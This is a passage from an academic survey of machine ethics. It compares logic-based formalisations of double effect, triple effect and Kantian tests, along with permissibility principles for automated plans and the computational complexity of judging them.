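| Gamma | 50 | 30 | permissible | forbidden |

Alpha fails the double effect test because it kills more people than it cures, and gamma fails because its deaths are a means to the good effect. In these results, "good" means helping patients. When Berreby and colleagues define good as respecting the right to life, double effect also permits alpha. The 65 patients whom alpha leaves unchanged then count in its favour, since nobody has violated their right.

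### Supposing the harm away

Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, replace the labels in their early program with a test. If an action aims at goal G and has a morally wrong effect E, they ask whether G would have failed to happen without E. If so, E is a means to G and the action is impermissible.

Their standard example compares two bombing raids that kill the same number of civilians. The terror bomber kills them to frighten the enemy into ending the war. The tactical bomber destroys a military target and foresees that nearby civilians will die. In the rules below, the arrow means "if".

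- Terror bombing: war ends ← enemy terrified; enemy terrified ← civilians killed; civilians killed ← civilian target bombed; civilian target bombed ← terror raid.
- Tactical bombing: war ends ← military target bombed; military target bombed ← tactical raid; civilians killed ← tactical raid.

The program first looks for assumptions that explain what happened, in this case that the raid took place. It then blocks the rule that leads to "civilians killed" and recalculates the outcome. The deaths were a means if the war no longer ends, as in terror bombing, and a side effect if it still does, as in tactical bombing. This test is close to HERA's, since both derive from Judea Pearl's work on causation.

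| System | Test for a means | Intention | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| HERA | makes the harm false | listed by the modeller | total above 0 |
| Deontic cognitive event calculus | removes everyone and everything involved in the harm | derived from obligations | total above γ |
| Berreby and colleagues' program | traces the actual chain | same as using as a means | harm no greater than benefit |
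| Pereira and Saptawijaya's program | makes the harm false | only as the agent's goal | not tested |

The difference shown in the last column can be enough to change the verdict. With one person on each track, HERA and the deontic cognitive event calculus would forbid throwing the switch because the total is 0, while Berreby and colleagues' program would permit it.

### The loop case

In a variant by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, the side track loops back towards the five. A heavy man is on the loop, and his body would stop the trolley. If he weren't there, the trolley would come round and kill the five. Pereira and Saptawijaya report that diverting the trolley seems permissible to most moral philosophers, and that 56% of the respondents in one psychological study agreed.

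Double effect forbids diverting the trolley in the loop case. In Pereira and Saptawijaya's program, hitting the man is a means because the five would not have been saved otherwise. The papers on the other systems do not work through the case, but their rules lead to the same verdict. The HERA model with c2 := ¬c1 describes both the loop and the footbridge, so HERA cannot distinguish them. F4 fails because the trolley would reach the five if the man were not there. If the situation model connects the loop to the main track, the solver will derive that the collision with the man prevents the collision with the five.

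The tests give different results when something else would have done the same job. Suppose a heavy object sits on the loop behind the man, so that the trolley would stop even if he were absent. The counterfactual tests then count his death as a side effect and permit the diversion, which seems right because his presence isn't needed. Berreby and colleagues' rule still forbids it, because his body is what actually stops the trolley. But suppose a terror bomber has a second squadron ready to bomb another city if his own raid fails. The war would have ended even if he had killed nobody, so a counterfactual test permits his raid, while a rule that traces the actual causal chain does not.

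Pereira and Saptawijaya have a partial remedy. When two allies bomb civilians together, their program tests what would happen if neither ally's killings occurred. Removing the second squadron's killings in the same way would make the terror bombing impermissible. But removing both the man and the object in the trolley case would also make the diversion impermissible, so the programmer has to decide which alternatives to remove, and the principle doesn't specify which.

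### The doctrine of triple effect

Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect to permit diverting the trolley in the loop case. She distinguishes doing something *in order that* an effect occur from doing it *because* the effect will occur. Her example is a host who wants to give a party but doesn't want to clean up alone. He gives the party because his guests will feel indebted and help him clean up, but not in order to make them feel indebted. Similarly, the bystander diverts the trolley to get it away from the five people on the track. This creates a new danger, that the trolley will loop back toward them, and he acts because the body of the man on the loop will stop it. According to Kamm, he does not act in order to hit the man.

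The doctrine of triple effect distinguishes between two kinds of reason, and a causal model has no obvious way to represent that distinction. Pereira and Saptawijaya instead ask whether anyone put the man on the track. In the loop case he is already there, so they count the diversion as permissible under triple effect. *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming* contrasts this with a version in which the loop is empty and the agent first pushes the man onto it. In that version, "If the man had not been pushed, the trolley would not have hit him" is true, so triple effect forbids the plan, as double effect does.

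These verdicts match Kamm's, but the substitute test is not equivalent to her distinction. It would permit terror bombing, a clear case of killing in order to achieve something, because nobody put the civilians in the city either.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe triple effect as allowing harm as a means as long as the agent does not explicitly intend it. They state that their formalisation covers this through F4, the condition on means, which is hard to follow because F4 forbids every harmful means, intended or not. Dropping F4 would give triple effect as they describe it, but the system would then also permit the push, which failed only F4 in their simulation.

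### How narrowly should a harm be described?

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that a terror bomber could claim not to intend anyone's death, because he only needs the civilians to seem dead until the enemy surrenders. Similarly, whoever pushes the man off the footbridge needs his body to stop the trolley but doesn't need him to die. If intended harms can be described this narrowly, the doctrine forbids almost nothing. Philosophers call this the closeness problem.

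In a causal model, whether a harm counts as a means or a side effect can depend on the choice of variables. A HERA model can describe the push with three consequences: the trolley hits the man (c1 := a1), he dies (c2 := c1) and the five die (c3 := ¬c1). Suppose only the deaths and survivals have utilities. Forcing c2 to be false leaves the five alive, because the collision still stops the trolley. The man's death is therefore a side effect, and HERA permits the push. Giving the collision a negative utility makes the push forbidden again. Similarly, in Lindner and colleagues' boat case, the boat stays afloat because the biggest person is no longer in it, and it would do so even if he could swim to safety.

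Foot argued that some effects are too close to what an agent intends to be treated as separate from it. She imagined explorers who blow up a man stuck in the mouth of their cave, and thought it absurd for them to claim that they meant only to blow him to pieces, not to kill him. Her example is persuasive, but it doesn't provide a general way for a program to measure closeness.

Warren Quinn changed the doctrine instead. In his version, it counts against an action that the agent intends to involve people in something that serves the agent's purpose and foresees that this will harm them, whether or not the agent intends the harm. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test gives similar results because it removes the whole person, not only the death. Without the man there is no collision, so the test forbids the push however finely the model divides it.

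However, their test fails when the same person suffers the harm and enjoys the benefit. Suppose that a painkiller makes a patient drowsy. If the patient were removed, no one would be left to feel relief, so the drowsiness counts as a means and the painkiller is forbidden. They acknowledge a problem of this kind with an example about a bat and a window, and call their definition a first attempt.

### Does intention matter at all?

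Thomson and T. M. Scanlon reject the idea that an agent's intentions determine whether an action is permissible. Thomson imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a target. She thinks it would be absurd to reply that this depends on his intentions, as though he had to examine his own mind rather than the situation on the ground. Scanlon argues that intentions matter when we assess the agent, and that the doctrine confuses this with assessing the action. In his view, terror bombing is wrong because it does not fall under the exceptions to the rule against killing, which cover attacks on military targets.

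In an example from Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, two self-driving cars each have to hit either a human or a dog, and each hits the dog. One car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Under F3b, its action violates the doctrine, while the other car's identical action does not. Thomson and Scanlon could say that each car is permitted to hit the dog, and that someone should repair the one that likes killing dogs.

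A defender of the doctrine can reply that intentions guide what an agent does when circumstances change. If the civilians moved to another district, the terror bomber would follow them and the tactical bomber would not. This is a good reason to find out what a self-driving car intends before letting it on the road. It is a weaker reason to call one of two identical actions impermissible, since Thomson and Scanlon can agree that intentions guide future behaviour without agreeing that they determine whether an action is permissible.

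The trolley and lying verdicts do not depend on who is right. Removing the ban on intending bad effects would change none of them, because every forbidden action also fails the condition on means or, for some encodings of the lie, the condition on the act itself. But ignoring intention can allow an extra benefit to turn a permissible action into a forbidden one. Suppose that, in the switch case, the organs of the person on the side track later save a patient, which the bystander neither wants nor needs to happen. The death is now a but-for cause of something good, so HERA's condition 4 forbids throwing the switch, as do the corresponding rules of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord and of Berreby and colleagues. Pereira and Saptawijaya avoid this result because they test the harm only against the agent's goal, which requires knowing something about what the agent intends.

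## Can Kantian tests be carried out by a theorem prover?

An agent's purpose matters even more in Kant's ethics, which judges an act and its purpose together. In 1785 Immanuel Kant proposed one supreme moral rule, the categorical imperative, and stated it in several ways, two of which researchers have formalised. The formula of universal law tells agents to act only on a maxim that they could also will as a law for everyone. A maxim is the rule an agent acts on, such as "when I am short of cash, I will falsely promise to repay a loan, to get easy money". The formula of humanity tells agents to treat everyone, themselves included, always as an end and never merely as a means.

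The first formula appeals to programmers because it names no particular actions or values and looks like a test of consistency, which a computer can carry out. Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considered three ways to build such a test. A machine could deduce the verdict directly from the facts. It could use a non-monotonic logic, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion, to reason with common sense. Or it could check how well a maxim coheres with its other commitments, much as people revise their beliefs when they learn something new.

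In *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Powers warns that the simplest version, a consistency test, may be vacuous and forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. The false-promise maxim doesn't, and it leads to a contradiction only if the machine is also given information about how lenders react when everyone lies to them. Powers did not formalise the test, and Lindner and Bentzen still called the first formula an open problem in 2018.

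### Treating someone merely as a means

Lindner and Bentzen formalised the formula of humanity instead. They kept the variables and equations of HERA's causal agency models but dropped the utilities. Their models list the goals of each action and record whom each action and consequence affects. The people who count morally, including the agent, are called patients.

An action treats a patient as an end if at least one of its goals affects that patient positively and none affects the patient negatively. For treating someone as a means, Lindner and Bentzen offer two readings. Under Reading 1, the action or something it causes must affect the patient and also be a but-for cause of a goal. Under Reading 2, it is enough that the action or something it causes affects the patient at all. The action is permissible if and only if

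⋀p (Means(p) → End(p)),

so everyone whom the action treats as a means must also be someone whom it treats as an end.

In one unusual example, Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice's delight. The equations are `alice_happy := give_flowers` and `celia_happy := alice_happy`, and Bob's only goal is `celia_happy`. Alice's happiness affects Alice and brings about the goal, so Bob treats her as a means. None of Bob's goals affects her positively, so he doesn't treat her as an end, and giving the flowers is forbidden. The utilitarian principle and double effect would both permit it, since nobody is worse off. If Bob adds `alice_happy` to his goals, giving the flowers becomes permissible.

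The table compares this case with the trolley and lying cases. Lindner and Bentzen discuss the cases in the first two rows. The other three rows show their definitions applied to the footbridge and to HERA's lying robot.

| Action | Patient at issue | Reading 1 | Reading 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give flowers to please Celia | Alice | forbidden | forbidden |
| Throw the switch | person on the side track | permissible | forbidden |
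| Push the man off the bridge | the man | forbidden | forbidden |
| Lie for the sake of Mr. Smith's health | Mr. Smith | permissible | permissible |
| Lie to Mr. Smith for the sake of a neighbour's health | Mr. Smith | forbidden | forbidden |

Reading 1 gives the usual pair of trolley verdicts and handles the closeness problem fairly well. It forbids the push as long as the model records that the collision affects the man in some way, so nobody has to decide whether being hit by the trolley is bad apart from the death that follows. The last two rows also differ, as they should, because the model now records who benefits.

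The fourth row is harder to accept as Kantian. Mr. Smith's false belief is a means to his health, but his health is the robot's goal, so the robot treats him as an end too. Lindner and Bentzen accept this kind of verdict in a less contentious case, where someone has a leg amputated to survive. But *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023) attributes the wrongness of a false promise to the deception itself, which forces someone into a situation without proper consent. Neither deception nor consent appears in the causal model. When Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice and intends to keep the money, the action is impermissible in the model because his goal affects Alice negatively. Lindner and Bentzen say that a correct interpretation of Kant is not their aim.

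The principle is strict enough to require a passenger to count the taxi driver's earnings among the goals of the ride, but it permits letting Alice drown, because someone who does so isn't using her for anything. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a second rule, under which the agent must choose, among the permissible actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. This rule requires the rescue, but it doesn't help with Kant's example of a man who wastes his talents, because both laziness and hard work have goals that benefit him. Lindner and Bentzen leave this case unsolved.

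HERA checks all of this with its model checker rather than a theorem prover. The attempts to use a theorem prover concern the formula of universal law and require a logic of obligation.

### Duties that apply after a violation

The simplest such logic, standard deontic logic, has one operator, O, where Op means that p ought to be the case. Two of its axioms matter here:

- O(p → q) → (Op → Oq), and
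- ¬(Op ∧ O¬p), so nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

Both look harmless, but the logic breaks down when somebody has already done wrong. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, give an example based on European data protection law. Simplified, it has three rules and a fact:

1. A company ought to process personal data lawfully: O(lawful).
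2. It ought to keep the data if the processing is lawful: O(lawful → keep).
3. If the processing is unlawful, it ought to erase the data: ¬lawful → O(¬keep).
4. The company has processed some data unlawfully: ¬lawful.

People have no difficulty with this. But by the first axiom, rules 1 and 2 yield O(keep), while rule 3 and the fact yield O(¬keep), and the second axiom rules out having both. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a theorem prover that derived this one within milliseconds also derived an obligation to kill Mary, a person named in the file.

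Rule 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which takes effect when someone violates another obligation. Dyadic deontic logics handle it by adding a condition to the obligation operator, so that O(q/p) means that q ought to be the case given p. One such logic, the logician Lennart Åqvist's system E, ranks possible worlds from better to worse, and O(q/p) is true if q holds in all the best of the worlds where p holds. Suppose the best worlds overall are those where the company processes the data lawfully and keeps it, and the best worlds with unlawful processing are those where it erases the data. Then the company ought to keep the data in general, but ought to erase it given unlawful processing. These obligations don't conflict, because they describe the best worlds in two different sets.

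### Changing the logic inside one prover

Nobody has settled which deontic logic is best, and writing a new prover for each candidate is slow. Benzmüller and colleagues built a framework called LogiKEy to avoid having to do this. They work mainly in Isabelle/HOL, an interactive theorem prover. The user states definitions and claims, and the software searches for proofs and checks every step. Its language is higher-order logic, which can express statements about properties and functions as well as individual things.

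LogiKEy translates each deontic logic into this language by defining the logic's operators. A proposition becomes a function that assigns true or false to each possible world. Åqvist's operator, applied to p and q, becomes the statement that q is true in all the best worlds where p is true. System E takes about 30 lines to define, and the user can then write formulas with the new operator without thinking about the translation. Isabelle's existing tools, including the counterexample finder Nitpick, work for every logic added this way.

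The logic forms the bottom layer, the moral or legal theory is built on it, and the particular case is on top. To change the logic, the user imports a different file at the bottom layer. In practice the rules usually need rewriting too, since a one-place operator has no separate argument for a condition. Restating the data protection rules in system E removes the contradiction. The library also contains standard deontic logic, a dyadic logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, and first experiments on a logic that uses explicit lists of norms instead of possible worlds.

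No procedure can settle every question in such an expressive language, so a search may run forever without an answer. Benzmüller and colleagues report that this has often not been an obstacle in their case studies. In the largest, they encoded the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that any agent must, to be consistent, respect the rights of all others to freedom and well-being. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) reports that the provers helped uncover hidden problems in that argument.

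### Can everyone act on the maxim?

*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) added the formula of universal law to Carmo and Jones's logic, which *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (2018) had already translated for Isabelle. The system represents a maxim as a triple (C, A, G), meaning "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G."

Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong when everyone acts on a bad maxim. On the logical reading, the act becomes impossible. For example, if everyone made false promises, promising would die out. But this reading does not rule out a mother killing her crying child to get some sleep, because she could still do so if every mother did the same. Singh therefore follows Christine Korsgaard's practical reading, on which the maxim defeats its own goal. If every mother acted this way, the sleepless mother might not have survived infancy.

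The formal version has four steps.

- A person *wills* a maxim if, in every world where C holds, that person does A.
- A maxim is *effective* for a person if G comes about exactly when that person wills it.
- A maxim is *not universalisable* if it is not effective when everyone wills it.
- A well-formed maxim that is not universalisable is prohibited.

Singh adds the last step to the logic as an axiom. "Well-formed" is meant to exclude maxims whose circumstances already include the act or the goal, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". Singh found that the axiom is inconsistent without this restriction. With the restriction, Nitpick found a model in which all the axioms hold.

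The main worked example is lying. Singh defines a lie as knowingly saying something false for a goal that requires someone to believe it, and assumes that if everyone utters a given falsehood, nobody will believe it. If everyone willed the maxim, nobody would believe the lie and its goal would fail, so lying is prohibited. Joking differs only in its goal, amusement, which doesn't require belief, so the same assumption gives no reason to prohibit joking. A third example is the murderer who comes to the door and asks where his intended victim is. Singh adopts Korsgaard's answer that the murderer is hiding his purpose, so the relevant maxim is lying to a liar, which the system classifies as permissible.

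However, a machine-checked proof shows only that a conclusion follows from the definitions as written, and the printed proof about lying uses neither the definition of a lie nor the assumption about trust. The cause seems to be the definition of "well-formed". This definition requires two statements to be false in every world: "if the circumstances hold, the goal is achieved" and "if the circumstances hold, the person does the act". In classical logic, an if–then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So in every world the circumstances hold, the goal fails and the person doesn't act. Such a person doesn't will the maxim, so "if everyone wills it, it is not effective" is trivially true. Read this way, the axiom prohibits every well-formed maxim, including "when thirsty, drink water to quench your thirst". The proof that joking is permissible also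 assumes a well-formed maxim, so it could succeed only if its assumptions contradicted each other.

Singh's tests would not have revealed this, because none of them checks whether the system permits an innocent maxim. The tests are eight properties that a Kantian system should have, such as never producing contradictory obligations, and being able to prohibit both conventional acts like promising and natural acts like killing. The Carmo–Jones logic by itself passes none of them. Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalisation, which holds that whatever is permissible for one person is permissible for everyone, passes two. Singh's passes all eight. A natural way to fix the problem is to require only that C fails to guarantee the act and the goal in *some* world, though Singh's consistency check would then need repeating.

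Olson takes the same practical reading in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, with proofs written by hand. The agent wills a universal law that everyone who has her purpose acts as she does. She also wills her own maxim, which commits her to the claim that her action brings about her purpose. The maxim is impermissible if the law and this claim together produce a contradiction. For example, Karli wants to murder a rival candidate to get a job and keep it securely. Somebody else also wants the job, so under the universal law that person murders Karli, and murdering her rival no longer secures the job for her.

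Olson's proof about false promises has a weaker foundation. It assumes that people believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones. Karli's own false promise is then enough to destroy all trust, so her maxim is contradictory even if nobody else adopts it, and the proof does not need the universal law. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches, and that formalising this will need words like "most" and "few" in place of "all" and "some".

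### Leaving the facts to observation

Both proofs rely on someone writing down how people would behave if a practice spread. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, propose getting this information from surveys or machine learning. They state three principles in logical notation but define no deductive system and use no prover. An agent's action plan has the form C(a) ⇒ A(a), meaning that agent a regards the reasons C as justifying the action A. The principles turn each plan into a "test proposition", and observation then determines whether it is true.

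Their generalisation principle is close to Kant's formula of universal law. The agent must be able to believe rationally that everyone with the same reasons could act the same way while those reasons still applied to her. For example, someone might steal a watch because she wants it and can get away with it. If everyone with these reasons did so, the shop would install security measures and she could no longer get away with it. One can check this prediction by asking shop owners whether they would react that way.

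The utility principle requires the action to produce at least as much expected benefit as any alternative that passes the other two tests. Here too, the verdict can depend on facts about people. For example, pulling out into moving traffic may be acceptable or dangerous depending on whether drivers expect it and make room.

The autonomy principle forbids plans that the agent must believe to be incompatible with someone else's ethical plans, unless that person has given informed consent. Unlike Lindner and Bentzen's principle, which concerns using people, it concerns interfering with their plans. Suppose a pedestrian plans to cross the road if no cars are coming, and a bystander pulls her out of the way of a car she hasn't seen. The bystander has not violated her autonomy, because her plan did not include crossing in front of a car.

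In another example, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while a second car follows closely behind. Kim and colleagues conclude that the driver must brake, because failing to brake is incompatible with the pedestrian's plans, whereas the driver can believe that braking might not cause a crash, even if a crash is likely. Since that possibility is enough, the autonomy principle permits any risk short of certainty. The principle also applies to failing to act, so in the switch case it forbids both throwing the switch, which is incompatible with the plans of the person on the side track, and not throwing it, which is incompatible with the plans of the five.

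### How should the maxim be worded?

The most serious objection to universal law tests is that the verdict depends on how specifically someone words the maxim. Suppose a man called John Doe restricts his maxim of lying for easy money to people with his name. The maxim then passes, since lies by so few people would not destroy trust. Wording can also make an innocent maxim fail. Critics of Kant point out that if every man acted on "when I am a man, I will marry a man", no more children would be born. Kantians reply that the real maxim is "when I love a man, I will marry him", which raises no such problem.

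Singh argues that a maxim should mention only morally relevant circumstances, and that a person's name isn't one. Singh concedes that this requires a definition of moral relevance, which the system lacks, and suggests that future programs might use rules of thumb or learn to formulate maxims from data. Until then, whoever enters the maxim decides which circumstances are relevant, and so largely determines the verdict.

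Olson removes circumstances from the maxim, leaving only the action and the purpose, and replaces individuals' names with variables. John Doe's trick then fails, but circumstances can return through the description of the action. In Olson's own example of a permissible maxim, a surgeon cuts into a *willing* patient, and the patient's consent would normally count as a circumstance. Olson also admits that murder might pass if someone described it as destroying a collection of cells, and that choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgement.

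Kim and colleagues say that a plan should state the most general conditions that the agent takes to justify the action. The thief's plan therefore refers to an item in a shop rather than a watch, because she would take anything she wanted and could get away with. This is the best of the three answers because it excludes John Doe's maxim without a theory of moral relevance, since his name is not really his reason for acting. But it doesn't deal with people whose reasons are sincere but narrow. If a thief would steal only from a shop that can easily bear the loss, and only when no employee would suffer for it, fewer people share her reasons, and shops might not react.

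The answer is also harder to apply to a machine, whose reasons are whatever its designer wrote down. Kim and colleagues give the example of an ambulance that uses its siren whenever this gets it to its destination sooner. The plan fails the test because drivers would ignore sirens if ambulances used them on every trip. If the designer adds "and a patient's life is in danger", the plan presumably passes, as it should. With "and the ambulance has the number 47" added instead, it would probably pass too, and nothing in the formula distinguishes the two additions.

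The formula of humanity avoids this problem because it does not universalise anything, but Lindner and Bentzen's version has a similar weakness in its list of goals. Bob's giving Alice flowers became permissible when he added her happiness to his goals, although he did nothing differently. A designer can make a robot's action permissible in the same way by adding one entry to a file, and the model checker cannot test whether the robot would still give Alice flowers if Celia weren't there to see them.

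## How is a whole plan judged rather than a single action?

Every verdict so far has concerned a single act, such as a lie, a push or a gift of flowers, but robots usually act on plans. An automated planner takes a description of the world, the available actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The obvious way to judge a plan is to apply the principle to each action in turn.

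Judging each action separately fails for a utilitarian. Suppose a care robot has to wake a patient at night (utility −1) to give her medicine she needs (utility +5). A check that looks only one step ahead forbids waking her, so she never gets the medicine. For this reason, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel argue in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019) that a principle should judge the plan as a whole. A step can also look harmless because its harm comes later. In *Moral Planning* (2018), a student project supervised by Lindner and Mattmüller, Benninger points out that throwing the switch in the trolley problem has no bad effect at the moment the bystander throws it.

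### The planning model

The situation model is now a planning task, Π = ⟨V, A, s₀, s⋆⟩. In the switch case, its four parts are as follows.

- V is the set of variables: the lever (left or right), the trolley (at the start, on the left track or on the right track), the one man and the five men (each alive or dead).
- A is the set of actions. The bystander has one, pull, which moves the lever to the other side. There is also a timed event, advance, which happens by itself at times 1 and 2. At time 1 the trolley takes the track that the lever selects, and at time 2 it kills whoever is there.
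- s₀ is the initial state, in which everyone is alive and the lever points right, towards the five.
- s⋆ is the goal, that the five are alive.

An action can have preconditions, and its effects can depend on the circumstances. The agent can also do nothing for a step. Facts and the agent's actions have utilities, with the same numbers as in HERA's switch case. A plan's value is the sum of the utilities of all facts in its final state, so pulling the lever scores +4 and doing nothing scores −4.

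In the smaller footbridge model, pushing changes the man from "on the bridge" to "dead on the track", and at time 1 the trolley kills the five if he is still on the bridge. The totals are again +4 and −4, but pushing itself has a utility of −1.

The plan's goal replaces HERA's list of intentions, so the agent intends exactly what the goal contains. Because only the final state is evaluated, the total does not include a harm that the plan later repairs. A modeller who wants to count such a harm can add a variable that becomes true when the harm happens and stays true.

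### Six principles for plans

Let sₙ be the final state of a plan. The plan is permissible under

- the **intrinsic-value principle** if none of its actions has a negative utility,
- the **utilitarian principle** if u(sₙ) ≥ u(s′) for every state s′ that the agent could have reached,
- the **do-no-harm principle** if every bad fact in sₙ would still hold at the end, whichever of the plan's actions the agent skipped,
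- the **Asimovian principle** if, for every bad fact in sₙ, nothing the agent could have done would have avoided it,
- the **do-no-instrumental-harm principle** if no bad fact in sₙ is a means to a goal, where a fact is a means if deleting it from the effects of some of the actions would make the goal fail, and
- the **double-effect principle** if it satisfies the intrinsic-value and do-no-instrumental-harm principles, its goal includes something good and nothing bad, and u(sₙ) > 0.

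| Principle | Pull the lever | Do nothing (switch) | Push the man | Do nothing (footbridge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic-value | permissible | permissible | forbidden | permissible |
| Utilitarian | permissible | forbidden | permissible | forbidden |
| Do-no-harm | forbidden | permissible | forbidden | permissible |
| Asimovian | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | permissible | permissible | forbidden | permissible |
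| Double-effect | permissible | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

Lindner and colleagues give all the verdicts on pulling and pushing. They discuss the option of doing nothing only under the utilitarian, do-no-harm and Asimovian principles, but its other entries follow from the definitions. The utilitarian row depends on reading "reachable" to exclude states in which the trolley is still on its way. Otherwise the initial state, where all six people are alive, would be better than the outcome of any plan.

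The Asimovian principle takes its name from Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. It forbids a robot to stand by while a patient chokes, which the do-no-harm principle allows. However, it applies to each harm separately, without weighing one against another. If a robot can save one patient's life only by waking another, the principle forbids both saving her and letting her die, since each involves a harm that the robot could have avoided. Every plan that passes the Asimovian test also passes the do-no-harm test, because the agent's alternatives include skipping some of the plan's steps.

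Double effect forbids doing nothing because the final state's total value is −4. This last condition is stranger than its counterpart in HERA because it counts everything in the final state, whereas HERA counts only what the action causes. If ten people die in an unrelated accident, at −1 each, the total after pulling the lever drops from 4 to −6. Pulling the lever then becomes forbidden, even though the result is still 8 better than doing nothing.

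The push is forbidden both because pushing is bad in itself and because the man's death is a means. The second reason depends on treating "dead on the track" as a single fact, so the closeness problem arises here too.

The loop case exposes an ambiguity in the definition of a means. The man on the loop is killed by a timed event, the trolley's arrival, and not directly by the bystander's actions. The published definition deletes effects from "actions in" the plan. If that phrase covers only the bystander's own actions, the death can never count as a means, and diverting the trolley is permissible. If it also covers timed events, diverting the trolley is forbidden. A preliminary definition in the 2018 workshop version of the paper explicitly included timed events.

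### Why the check must skip every combination of steps

Suppose that a robot vacuums a patient's bedroom and then switches on a noisy washing machine, and that either noise alone would wake her. Removing one step at a time would suggest that neither step causes the harm, because the other noise would still wake her. The check has to remove both steps together to show that the plan causes the harm.

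Checking what would happen without the whole plan isn't enough either. Suppose the trolley is far enough away for the bystander to throw the switch and then throw it back. The five die, as they would have if he had done nothing. But if he had skipped just one of the two steps, they would have lived. The do-no-harm principle therefore forbids this plan but permits him to do nothing. Lindner and colleagues intend this kind of result, and they contrast their principle with an earlier one by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni (1994), which allows a harm at the end of a plan if it was already there at the beginning.

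If skipping a step makes a later step impossible, the program skips the later step too and continues. Without this rule, most shortened plans would fail to run.

The test handles several sufficient causes only if they all belong to the agent's plan. Under the test, an agent who poisons someone and then shoots him causes his death, because the victim would survive if the agent skipped both steps. If somebody else administered the poison, the principle permits the shot, as HERA's principle does.

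The test for a means also has to consider combinations, since a plan can produce the same effect more than once. But it improves on an earlier definition by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, the second of theirs, which was meant for use with planners. As Lindner and colleagues describe that definition, an effect is a means to a later effect if some action in the plan before the later effect required it. Suppose a robot announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, and then serves Bob first and Alice second. Serving Bob requires that he wants tea, and Alice gets hers afterwards, so the definition would count Bob's wanting tea as a means to Alice's having it. The newer test doesn't count it as a means, because Alice still gets her tea if Bob's wish is deleted.

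Lindner and colleagues show with an abstract example that the do-no-harm principle can permit a plan that is forbidden by the do-no-instrumental-harm principle, which rules out harm only when it is a means. In a footbridge version, the bridge would be about to collapse onto the track just after the trolley has passed. The man will end up dead on the track whether or not anyone pushes him, so the do-no-harm principle permits the push. But the five die unless he is on the track when the trolley comes, so his death is still a means to saving them, and the do-no-instrumental-harm principle forbids the push.

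### How long does a verdict take?

Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. Lindner and colleagues proved which class the problem of judging a plan belongs to under each principle.

| Principle | Difficulty of checking a plan |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic-value | linear time |
| Do-no-harm | co-NP-complete |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | co-NP-complete |
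| Double-effect | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimovian | PSPACE-complete |

Linear time means that a plan twice as long takes about twice as long to check. The program reads through the list of actions and looks for a negative number.

A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Proving that a plan violates the do-no-harm principle only requires naming one bad fact and one set of steps whose omission would have avoided it. A "yes" answer has no known short proof, because it requires showing that no set of omissions would have avoided any bad fact. A co-NP-complete problem is as hard as any in co-NP. The proof for do-no-harm starts from the standard problem of whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. It turns the formula into a plan in which each of the first steps makes one variable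 true, so choosing which steps to skip amounts to finding values that satisfy the formula.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Planning is one of the hardest of them, and the proof for the utilitarian principle shows that judging a plan can be just as hard. The proof adds two facts, worth 1 each, to an arbitrary planning problem. One action makes the first fact true at any time. Another makes the second fact true, but only after the agent has reached the original goal. A plan that consists of the first action alone scores 1, and it is permissible exactly when the original goal cannot be reached, since otherwise the agent could score 2. A program that always judged such plans quickly could therefore quickly determine whether the goal of any planning problem can be reached.

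A plan of n steps has 2ⁿ combinations of steps to keep or skip, which is 1,024 for ten steps and about a trillion for forty. Many checks finish much sooner, because a plan with no bad facts in its final state passes immediately, and a single combination is enough to show that a plan is impermissible. The slowest plans to check are the permissible ones that end with some harm the agent could not have avoided.

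*On the computational complexity of ethics* (Stenseke, 2024) extends this kind of analysis to consequentialist, duty-based and virtue-based theories. It begins with the example of a salad bar. Good ingredients can taste terrible together, so finding the best salad requires considering every combination. Thirty ingredients give more than a billion combinations, which would take 34 years to check at one per second. Faster machines only postpone the problem, since at a billion salads per second, 50 ingredients take 13 days and 60 take about 37 years. (Stenseke prints "37 billion years", apparently by mistake.) Uncertainty, other agents' strategies and learning add further difficulties. Stenseke finds that most of the problems these theories pose are intractable, meaning that the time needed outgrows any fixed power of the input's size, and concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible".

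The conclusion rules out only a perfect machine, meaning one that finds the theory's ideal answer in every possible case within a realistic time. It doesn't rule out a machine that finds the ideal answer for a care robot's short plans, or one that settles for a good answer. Stenseke presents the choice as a trade-off between optimality and efficiency. The conclusion also doesn't show that machines are at a disadvantage to people, who can't check a trillion combinations either. But accepting a less than ideal answer suits some principles better than others. A utilitarian robot that stops searching early may still have found a plan that is nearly the best, but a do-no-harm check that stops early may give the wrong verdict because it missed the one combination that mattered.

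### Generating permissible plans

A robot needs to find permissible plans as well as check those it is given. Benninger modified A*, a standard search method that always extends the partial plan with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. The modified version adds a penalty for each bad fact that the agent could have avoided by skipping steps. It keeps penalized partial plans because a later step might still repair the harm.

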